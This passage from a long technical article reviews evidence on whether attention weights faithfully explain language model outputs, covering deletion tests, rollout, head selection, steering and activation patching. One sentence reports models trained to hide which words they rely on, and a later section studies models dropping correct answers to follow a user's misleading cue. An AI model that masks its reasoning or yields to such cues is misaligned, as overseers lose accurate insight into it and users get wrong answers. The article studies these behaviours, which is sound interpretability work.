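They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for this review. They also searched for weights as far as possible from the original ones that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. The search often found weights close to this maximum distance.

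Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, since changing the attention weights usually changed the model's output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records indicate diabetes so clearly that the model needs to attend to them.

The search kept the encoder's vectors fixed and set the weights separately for each text. It therefore assumes that weights count as an alternative even if the model's attention layer would never compute them. It also assumes that a good explanation must be the only one.

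### Removing items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They did not test whether it ranks the original words. Their models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. To remove a vector, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1.

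Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision of models that attend to whole sentences. Repetition probably explains part of this, because several sentences may each be enough to show that a question is about sports.

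Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed. If the decision changes after six removals in order of attention weight but after only two in another order, ranking by attention weight places some of the decisive items too low. They compared the attention order with a random order, an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and an order based on the product of weight and gradient.

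Removing words in order of attention often changed the decision with fewer removals than a random order, but ordering by gradient usually took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Some models attended to hundreds of words, and a large share of these had to be removed before the decision changed, so even a perfect ranking would have given a very long explanation.

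How much the encoder mixed information between positions mattered here too. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when the encoder could combine only neighboring words. Without any encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better.

The test somewhat favors gradients, because they estimate the effect of changing an attention weight, which is what the test does. It still shows that better rankings than attention weight existed. The test also records only whether the model's decision changes, so removing an item could reduce the model's confidence from 99% to 60% and count as having no effect.

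### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. They proposed four tests on recurrent models with two output classes.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether its tasks needed attention at all. Replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones and retraining the model lowered F1 from .775 to .706 on a diabetes dataset, but only from .964 to .960 on one news dataset. The paper dropped two news datasets, arguing that a task that doesn't need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything.

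They then trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It hardly varied on SST, but for patients without diabetes it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable. This only partly supports the defense of attention, because it also means that one model's attention weights may depend on its random starting point.

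For the third test, they built a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbors, and gave it attention weights from elsewhere. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network too. The fourth test trained a whole model as an adversary:

loss = difference from the original outputs − λ × distance from the original attention weights

Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary has to use one set of parameters that works for every text. They also gave the adversary's attention weights to the simple network. The table shows the network's F1 with attention weights from each source.

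| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| the simple network itself | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
| original recurrent model | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| trained adversary | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

The original model's weights helped on all four tasks. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The adversary's weights worked well on the anemia task, but its attention was also closer to the original model's on that task.

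The adversary's results are better evidence for Jain and Wallace's claim. On IMDb, its attention differed from the original model's by an average distance of 0.615, close to the maximum, but its F1 was about the same (0.905 versus 0.902). On diabetes, the distance was 0.646 and F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690. On some tasks, then, a single model can produce very different attention across all examples and still predict about as well as the original.

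However, the adversary is a different model with its own encoder, so it may actually rely on different words or store the same information at different positions. Its attention therefore does not show that the original model's attention was unfaithful.

### Why another set of weights need not refute the first

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention offers one possible explanation, but not the only one. Suppose that "waste" and "awful" each have a score of 4 for "negative", "movie" has a score of 0, and the model averages these scores using its attention weights. Weights of 0.7 on "waste", 0.1 on "awful" and 0.2 on "movie" give 2.8 + 0.4 + 0, or 3.2. Swapping the weights on "waste" and "awful" gives the same result, so the model didn't have to attend mainly to "waste" to reach this output. But "waste" still supplied 2.8 of the 3.2 in the original calculation.

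Long texts leave a lot of freedom in choosing attention weights, as in Brunner and colleagues' proof. An average IMDb review in these experiments has 179 weights that can be adjusted to match a single output.

Mixing between positions could explain why the output stays the same when the alternative weights move attention to "was". That word expresses no opinion, so if attending to it gives a confident negative verdict, the encoder has probably copied the opinion there from other words. Both sets of weights may then use information from "waste".

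The case against attention has four premises:

| Premise | Jain and Wallace | Wiegreffe and Pinter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that explain an output should agree with other importance scores. | Accept, though they do not call those scores ground truth | Do not contest |
| In recurrent models, they agree only weakly. | Accept | Accept |
| If weights explain an output, very different weights should change it. | Accept | Reject, because an output can have several explanations |
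| Very different weights often leave the output unchanged. | Accept | Accept for some tasks, but require weights that a trained model produces |

The reply has premises of its own:

| Premise | Wiegreffe and Pinter | Jain and Wallace |
|---|---|---|
| Only weights that a trained model produces count as alternatives. | Accept | Reject, while admitting that their own weights may be unlikely ones |
| One valid explanation is enough. | Accept | Prefer that a model highlight every plausible explanation, but admit that others may settle for one |
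| Weights that help a simple network carry information about which words matter. | Accept | Did not address, as the test came later |

The reply's three premises, even if true, do not establish faithfulness, because a word can help predict the label without being the word that the original model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the information in the weights as independent of the model, and they caution anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace do not prove that attention never explains an output, but they do show that a picture of the weights is not enough to establish what the model relied on.

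Pruthi and colleagues strengthened that warning in 2020 by training models to give little weight to words they still relied on.

### Length and direction

Later methods add information that the raw weight leaves out. In a model with one attention layer, removing a token takes its weighted vector out of the sum. The token's effect on the output score is then roughly:

effect = attention weight × length of vector × direction

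Direction runs from 1, for a vector that raises the score as much as its length allows, to −1, for one that lowers it as much. The full formula has another factor, the length of the gradient, but this is the same for every token. Suppose a model judges the made-up review "good, then horrible" to be negative:

| Word | Weight | Vector length | Weight × length | Direction | Effect on "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
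| "good" | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.90 |
| "then" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| "horrible" | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 |

The raw weight ranks "good" first. Including vector length puts "horrible" first, but only the last column shows that "good" counts against the verdict. Serrano and Smith's product of weight and gradient estimates that column, which helps explain why ranking by the product often needed the fewest removals.

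Kobayashi and colleagues multiply each token's attention weight by the length of its vector, which corrects for attention sinks and other tokens with short vectors. In BERT, they found that rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75) but did not get more attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which the attention weights do not show. But length alone does not show whether a token supports or opposes the model's output.

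Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether explanations get this direction right. They removed the token with the largest score and recorded the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. If a token with a positive score opposes the answer, removing it raises confidence, which counts as a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask.

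| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| weight × size of gradient, ignoring its sign | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot mark a token as opposing the answer, but this limitation explains only part of the violations. Multiplying the weight by the size of the gradient also gives only positive scores, yet it halved the violation rate on Yelp. The gradient evidently helps to identify a more relevant token, as well as to show whether that token supports or opposes the answer.

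The test assumes that a large attention weight is meant to indicate support. If the weight is read only as a sign of importance, for or against, a violation is not necessarily an error. But a doctor will probably take a laboratory result highlighted by a diagnostic tool as evidence for the diagnosis, and that reading could be wrong in a substantial minority of cases. Violations also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to their models.

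### Combining weights across layers

Attention rollout, one of Abnar and Zuidema's methods, tries to trace weights in late layers back to the original words. For each layer, it averages the heads' weights into a table A. It then mixes A equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the information each position keeps, and multiplies the tables from all the layers:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

rollout = Â(last layer) × … × Â(first layer)

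Suppose a two-layer model reads "waste time" and classifies it from a special token. In the first layer, "time" gives "waste" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while the other positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the special token gives "time" 0.9 and "waste" 0.1, which makes "time" look nine times as important. Rollout averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix. In the first layer, "time" then takes 0.4 from "waste" and 0.6 from itself. In the second, the special token takes 0.5 from itself, 0.45 from "time" and 0.05 from "waste". The rollout for "waste" is 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 0.23, and the rollout for "time" is 0.45 × 0.6, or 0.27.

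Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the model's confidence in the right answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects averaged 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention across 2,000 sentences. But raw attention reached 0.69 in the first layer, so rollout's advantage was mostly in deeper layers.

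The improvement did not carry over well to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when it classified film reviews. The rank correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout still uses only attention weights, so it can't detect a short or opposing vector. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticized the original evaluation because it did not compare rollout with any established attribution method except raw attention.

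In generative models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which biases rollout toward the beginning of the text. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this bias before using rollout on such models.

### Deletion tests in generative models

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested attention in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models judged film reviews and answered yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). Huang and Chan deleted tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the answer changed. A higher score means answers changed sooner, which indicates a better ranking of the tokens.

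| Ranking | Llama, IMDb | Llama, SST | Llama, BoolQ | Mistral, IMDb | Mistral, SST | Mistral, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | .177 | .287 | .229 | .189 | .290 | .234 |
| last-layer attention | .257 | .331 | .239 | .272 | .355 | .278 |
| input × gradient | .193 | .306 | .296 | .195 | .284 | .302 |
| Value Zeroing | .262 | .346 | .249 | .242 | .349 | .258 |

Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting each token's value vector to zero. It took about 45 seconds per IMDb review in Llama, compared with 0.3 seconds for reading attention.

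Attention beat the random order in every column and had the best average of all the methods in Mistral. Serrano and Smith's finding that gradients outperform attention therefore doesn't hold in general, although they used a different kind of gradient. Attention was clearly better than input × gradient on film reviews, but on BoolQ it was worse in both models and barely beat chance in Llama. BoolQ is closer than film reviews to diagnosis from a patient record, because the model has to find a specific fact in a passage.

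As with sufficiency scores, deletion can leave unnatural text, so a change of answer may partly reflect damaged input. An alternative is to erase tokens at random, with probabilities set by their scores. Huang and Chan found that this favored methods with high average scores. On IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average and looked better than gradient methods that kept about 20. They corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method kept the same expected share π of the m tokens:

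(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

With this correction, one test measured how much of the original output survived when the model kept mainly high-scoring tokens, and attention beat random scores in both models. A second test measured how much the output changed when those tokens were removed. Attention was about level with random scores, at .507 against .499 in one model and .768 against .779 in the other. In the first model, even the best method reached only .520, so the test barely separated any method from chance. In Llama 3.1 70B, attention did better than random scores, at .416 against .377.

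Reading attention from only the last layer is crude when a model has hundreds of heads. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) compared a simple average over all heads with a weighted one. They used each average to score the parts of a text by their estimated influence on a sentence the model wrote. To test the scores, they removed the five highest-scoring parts and measured how much the sentence's probability fell. They also removed random sets of parts and checked whether the scores predicted the effects.

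The simple average did quite poorly in Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. In one example, the model answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal using a report of an American football game. Head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to the three relevant distances (27, 21 and 25 yards), but averaging obscured this and gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

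score of a passage = Σ θₕ × attention from the answer to the passage in head h

To find the coefficients θ, they removed a random half of the tokens from each of 2,000 training examples, repeating this 32 times per example with a new random half. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted the resulting changes in probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand.

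AT2 consistently beat the simple average and a gradient method. It came close to a method that runs many new removal experiments for every text. The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and DeepSeek-distill, one of the models from the diagnosis trial. For DeepSeek-distill, the tests traced final answers to both the model's written reasoning and the text it had read.

This is the best evidence so far that attention weights can help explain generative models. But it took removal experiments to identify the heads whose weights were reliable. The score is also a sum, so it may mislead when two passages contain the same information and either one would be enough.

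The head score in the diagnosis trial measures agreement with the annotators' marks, whereas AT2 gives a head a large coefficient if its attention predicts the effect of removing text. A head could score well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Coefficients learned before fine-tuning may no longer be valid once training has moved a head's attention, so researchers would need to repeat the removal experiments on the fine-tuned model.

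## Whether the selected heads cause the answer

AT2 needed tens of thousands of runs to learn which heads' attention predicted the effect of removing text. Most researchers choose heads with less computation, by where the heads attend or by what a classifier can detect in their output. Neither method shows that the answer depends on those heads. To test this, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

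### Ways of choosing heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy. They hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. A head gets credit for a needle token if its largest attention weight falls on that token just as the model writes it:

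retrieval score = needle tokens credited to the head / tokens in the needle

A head credited with 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Fine-tuned models had nearly the same retrieval heads as the models they came from.

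The Etiology-Aware Score from the diagnosis trial also uses each head's largest weight, but it gives a point for any marked token, whatever the model is writing. The retrieval score is better evidence of copying because the token the head attends to must match the one the model writes. That requirement also makes it miss heads that use a passage without repeating it. For example, a head that reads a lipase result and helps produce the word "pancreatitis" would score zero. Zhang, Yin and colleagues drop the copying condition in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* and add up attention scores with respect to the question, using a few examples from realistic tasks. The retrieval score is still used, for instance in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026).

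Other researchers use probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a head's output. For *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o split 570 questions into 3,402 steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as retrieval, calculation or inference, and human annotators checked the labels. The researchers then trained a probe to predict a step's function from the heads' outputs, and ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the probe's predictions.

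Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, labelled a step as non-linear reasoning if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and as linear otherwise. For each attention head, they trained a probe to predict this label from the head's output at the end of the step. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, some probes were right more than 85% of the time.

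A successful probe shows that a head's output differs between the labelled kinds of step, but the model may not use that difference. If a head detects the word "Wait", its probe would score highly even if no later layer used the head's output.

| Basis for choosing heads | What a high score means | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score | The head attends most to the token that the model then writes | Heads that use text without repeating it |
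| Probe | The head's output differs between labelled kinds of step | Whether the model uses that difference |
| Effect on the output | Changing the head changes the answer | Heads whose work other heads can take over, and roles outside the test prompts |

### Removing, blocking and patching

To remove a head, researchers multiply its output by zero or a very small number, or replace it with the head's average output. They then run the model on the same text and compare the results. Any damage to a model can lower its accuracy, so they also need to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

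Wu and colleagues removed the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total. Every model they tested then scored below 50 on the needle test, while removing random heads had a much smaller effect. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluent sentences but made up the answer, for instance recommending a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Removing these heads also hurt Mistral 7B's performance when it reasoned step by step, but hardly affected it when it answered directly. Step-by-step answers often refer back to the question, so this result fits the idea that the heads fetch information from the text.

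When Ma and colleagues suppressed the heads that their probe associated with calculation, the number of school math problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved fell from 82 out of 100 to 38. Their comparison with random heads is harder to interpret because it measured how often the output stayed similar to the original, whether or not it was correct. On retrieval steps, 8% of this model's outputs stayed similar after removing the retrieval heads, compared with 85% after removing random heads. On calculation steps, 66% stayed similar after removing the calculation heads, compared with 83% after removing random heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the calculation heads disrupted calculation less than removing random heads did.

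The functional labels are also imprecise. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the retrieval heads left 33% of knowledge-recall outputs similar, while removing the recall heads left 38%. On a second measure of similarity, removing the recall heads had the larger effect.

Blocking attention keeps the head but stops it from attending from chosen positions to a span of text. Researchers do this by subtracting a very large number from the corresponding query-key products before the softmax. The span's weights become zero, and the head's other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. Researchers can also weaken attention by multiplying the span's weights by a factor λ and rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. If a head gives a span 0.4 of its weight and λ is 0.1, the new share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.6), or about 0.06. Even complete blocking cuts only the direct route, because other tokens may already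 have copied the span's information.

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same question with and without a misleading hint. Researchers run the model without the hint and save a head's output at a chosen position. They then run it with the hint, insert the saved output at that position and let the later layers run as usual. If the model returns to the answer it gave without the hint, the head carried some of the hint's effect. Because the saved output comes from a normal run, inserting it is less likely to disrupt the model than setting the head's output to zero. However, patching cannot detect anything a head does identically for both inputs.

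### COMPASS and the heads that carry correctness

Many heads have activity that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) tested which of these heads could be used to improve the answers. They told models to answer math problems directly and saved every head's output at the last token of the prompt. A head's correctness direction is its average output before correct answers minus its average output before incorrect ones. Steering a head means adding a multiple of this direction to its output while the model runs, which leaves its attention weights at that step unchanged.

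To choose heads, they compared the first tokens of correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. For each token in the vocabulary, Δp is its frequency at the start of correct answers minus its frequency at the start of incorrect ones. The score for a head is:

score = (UᵀΔp) · (Wσθ)

Here θ is the correctness direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the spread of the head's outputs along it. W is the head's output matrix, and U is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each possible next token. The formula estimates how much steering would favor the tokens that begin correct answers. If Δp is 0.3 for "To" and −0.2 for the dollar sign, a head that raises the score of "To" by 2 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 1 gets 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.8. A head that raises both scores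 by 2 gets 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.2.

The formula leaves out what later layers do to a head's output, so it works best near the end of the model. Dutta and colleagues therefore took the eight highest-scoring heads from a band of late layers. They chose the band and the steering strength by accuracy on 300 separate problems. For comparison, they steered the eight heads whose probes best predicted correctness, using the same kind of direction. The table shows accuracy in percent on school math (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH-500).

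| Model | Test | No steering | Heads with the best probes | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

COMPASS improved accuracy in all six cases, while steering the heads with the best probes lowered accuracy in five of them. The average gain on GSM8K was 23 points, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 16. When told to reason step by step, the unsteered models scored 83.4%, 92.3% and 96.1% on GSM8K. COMPASS matched that accuracy in Llama and came close in Qwen.

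COMPASS's advantage over the probe method could come from restricting the search to late layers. To test this, Dutta and colleagues steered eight random heads from the same layers in Llama on MATH-500. Accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 40.8% without steering and 45.0% with the selected heads. Pushing the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. These results support the selection rule, but the selected heads beat the random ones by only about 20 problems out of 500. Qwen gained more than 20 points on MATH-500, so testing random heads there would have been more informative.

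The effect is concentrated in a few heads. On GSM8K, steering a single head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, more than half of the gain from steering all eight. Reversing the direction in the selected heads lowered accuracy to 46.8%.

Steering apparently makes the model show its working even when it is told to answer directly. In one problem, Mary gets 1 kg of milk a day from each of 15 sheep and 2 kg from each of another 15. Without steering, Llama answered 15 kg. With steering, it began with "To find the total milk collected", worked out both halves and reached 45 kg. For Llama, the best band was the last layer alone, where a head can influence only the next token. The steered heads may therefore do little more than start a derivation that other parts of the model carry out. Beginning each answer with "To" and steering no heads would test this, but the published ablations do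 not include it.

Probes do better when the target is the style of reasoning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues took the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes and subtracted their average output during non-linear steps. The number of reasoning steps changed with the strength of the intervention, but hardly changed when they did the same to the 7% with the least accurate probes. Those heads may have been mostly inactive, however, so random heads would have been a fairer comparison.

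The final method was most accurate when it steered about 38% of all heads, which hardly suggests a small, specialized group. With steering, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 72.5% to 90% on AMC23, a 40-problem competition test, while writing 38% fewer tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote about a third fewer tokens on the harder AIME problems, but its accuracy did not improve.

### Attention to a misleading cue

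Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced this effect to particular heads and measured where those heads attend, so attention and causal effect can be compared directly. They used multiple-choice questions with four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. A question counts as a flip if the model answers it correctly without the cue but chooses the cued wrong option when the cue is present.

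To find the heads, Gupta and colleagues patched them one at a time, replacing each head's output at the last token before the answer with its output from the prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many flips this undid, then patched the top eight together. Across the four kinds of cue, this undid 92% of flips in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight. In the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the top eight undid only 44%, so the effect was spread across more heads.

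The selected heads affect the answer more as a group than individually. In four of five models, replacing the most influential head with its average output reduced flips barely more than replacing a random head. A researcher who removed heads one at a time would probably have concluded that none of them mattered.

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no assistant training, three times, each time on a different set of 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. Patching the same eight heads undid 54%, 69% and 73% of the flips in the resulting models, while patching random sets of heads undid at most 3%. Some of the test questions had also been used to select the heads, which may make the result look slightly better, but the difference from random heads is too large for this overlap to explain.

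They called a head a reader if, at the last token before the answer, its largest attention weight fell most often on the letter of the cued option. They called it a writer if patching it undid many flips but its largest weight usually fell elsewhere. The reader attention rate is the share of questions on which a reader's largest weight falls on the cued letter, averaged here over three readers. The next column shows how often each model chose the cued answer on a set of questions where cues had misled the instruction-tuned Llama.

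| Fine-tuning of the base model | Reader attention rate | Chose the cued answer | Flips undone by patching eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 assistant examples | 65–76% | 86–94% | 54–73% |
| 200 programming examples | 24–35% | 81–91% | 37–58% |
| Full assistant training, 939,000 examples | 55% | 80% | not reported |

Models trained on programming examples attended to the cued letter less than half as often as models trained on assistant examples, but followed the cue almost as often. They also followed it at least as often as the fully trained model, whose reader heads attended to the letter much more. The attention rate is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a cue affects the answer.

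Patching the three readers alone undid at most 4% of flips. Later layers run normally after patching, so this figure includes any influence the readers have through later heads. In a related test, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question made the untuned base model follow cues. Patching three readers and three writers together undid 53% of those flips, while patching the writers alone undid 48% and the readers alone 2%. Selecting heads by their attention to the cue would have picked the readers and missed nearly all of the effect.

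The readers' attention may partly result from the answer. The cued letter also appears in the list of options, and a head may attend to it because the model is about to choose it. Gupta and colleagues checked this in two other models, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using prompts with no cue. When the model happened to choose the letter that the cue would have suggested, the readers attended to that letter 22% to 47% of the time, compared with only 4% when the model answered correctly. With a cue present, the rate was 66% to 91% when the model followed the cue and 14% to 18% when it resisted. Some of this difference would exist without any cue, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that attention to the cue changes the answer.

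Another experiment shows, though, that attention weights do affect these answers. Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 each have published versions from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and a suggested answer sways the later versions more easily. The researchers ran each version with the other's attention weights in six middle layers, just below the first reader, and changed nothing else. This moved the effect of the suggestion 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. Swapping the weights in random sets of six layers that excluded the readers and main writers moved it less than 30% of the way. In earlier controls, some random sets of layers in Tulu had worked as well as the middle ones, apparently because they included the main writer's layer.

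Changing only the readers' attention had no such effect in Tulu and accounted for less than half of the difference in OLMo. So the attention weights that matter most are mainly outside the heads that most visibly attend to the cue. This is a direct problem for methods that select heads by their attention to annotated text.

### Attention to written reasoning

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before their final answer, but the answer may not depend on it. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, including DeepSeek-distill from the diagnosis trial. Using 100 math problems per model, the researchers measured how much attention each head directed from the final answer to the trace. Most of the heads with the highest values were in the middle layers, such as layers 14 to 22 of 28 in DeepSeek-distill. The researchers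 call them Reasoning-Focus Heads.

As the model writes its answer, these heads often attend to the trace in parallel, first to its beginning and then to later steps. This progression tends to stop near words such as "wait", where the model had started to check its work or try another approach. Few of these heads were among the top retrieval or induction heads. However, a large attention total can be misleading because the trace is usually much longer than the question. One head in the Llama model's first layer ranked highly only because it spread its attention almost evenly over earlier text.

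The researchers suggest that these heads could help trace errors. In one algebra problem, the smallest model lost a constant term after writing "C is 0" without justification. One head attended strongly from that statement to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0 and can be ignored. The model may plausibly have confused the cubic term with the constant, but testing this would require blocking attention to the remark and checking whether the mistake disappeared.

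To test whether answers depend on the trace, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of simple questions. In one pair, the first question asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and the second asked the same about a hexagon. They edited the traces to have matching lengths and endings, then copied the vector at the token that stated the answer from one trace into the other. In some layers, the effect reached about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model fully adopts the other answer.

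In the middle layers, patching this token gradually stopped working, while patching the position just before the final answer began to work. This suggests that information moves from the trace to the answer in roughly the same layers as the Reasoning-Focus Heads. But the researchers replaced the whole vector at a position, not the output of individual heads, so other heads may have moved the information. The patched token also stated the trace's conclusion, so the model may have just copied it into the final answer. That is the simplest way for an answer to depend on reasoning, and it doesn't show that the earlier steps mattered.

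Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied those earlier steps sentence by sentence. They used 20 traces, averaging about 144 sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They looked for receiver heads, in which a few sentences get far more attention from later text than the rest. The 16 clearest receiver heads tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60. The correlation was also fairly high for random heads, at .45. Sentences containing plans, doubts or checks of earlier work got the most attention, and calculations got little.

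To measure a sentence's influence without looking inside the model, they had the model generate 100 continuations from just before that sentence. They kept the continuations in which the replacement sentence meant something different, and compared them with 100 continuations that included the original. If the sentence mattered, the two groups should differ in their later text or final answers. By this measure too, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations. A calculation may be essential to the answer, but an earlier plan has often already determined that the model will do it.

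Sentences that got more attention from receiver heads also tended to have more influence on later text, but the average rank correlation was .22, so this attention gives only a rough indication of which sentences matter. Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, so the heads do seem to help the model answer correctly.

The researchers also blocked attention to one sentence at a time, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. These effects had an average correlation of only .20 with those from the rewritten traces, or .34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces.

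The two methods disagree partly because they measure different effects. Blocking leaves the later text in place, including anything it repeats from the blocked sentence. If the model calculates 12 in one sentence and repeats it in the next, blocking the first may have little effect further on. The rewriting test replaces the sentence and lets the model write something else from that point. Attention's low agreement with the rewriting test therefore does not prove that attention is uninformative about direct effects, since blocking, which is also a causal test, agreed with rewriting no better.

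### Roles outside the test dataset

Even a well-controlled experiment shows a head's role only on the texts used to test it. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a visualization tool, to study heads across a broad sample of text. Earlier research had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that measures the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Using HeadVis, they found that the same head also connects the two parts of a split word or a year. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a narrower range than the examples had suggested.

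Another head had appeared to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly contained such a question. In sentiment labels and dialogue, it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. Luger and colleagues think a single general function may explain these behaviors, but they have not described it precisely enough to test.

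A test can also confirm a hypothesis almost perfectly while covering only part of what a head does. The researchers suspected that the head from the "Ivory Coast" example connects places with items that do not belong with them. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any other city. But in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

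The heads that respond to misleading cues may have a similarly limited role. Gupta and colleagues also tested them on open questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. Patching the heads in the instruction-tuned Llama undid only 4 of 56 flips, one more than patching the best random set of heads.

A head chosen for attention supervision using patient records may have other functions in other texts. Training it to attend to clinical findings could interfere with those functions, and tests limited to diagnosis would not detect the damage. When Cho and colleagues trained heads to attend to the right labels, accuracy on other tasks fell by about ten points, perhaps partly because the training disrupted the heads' other functions.

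## Using attention to decide which reasoning steps to reward

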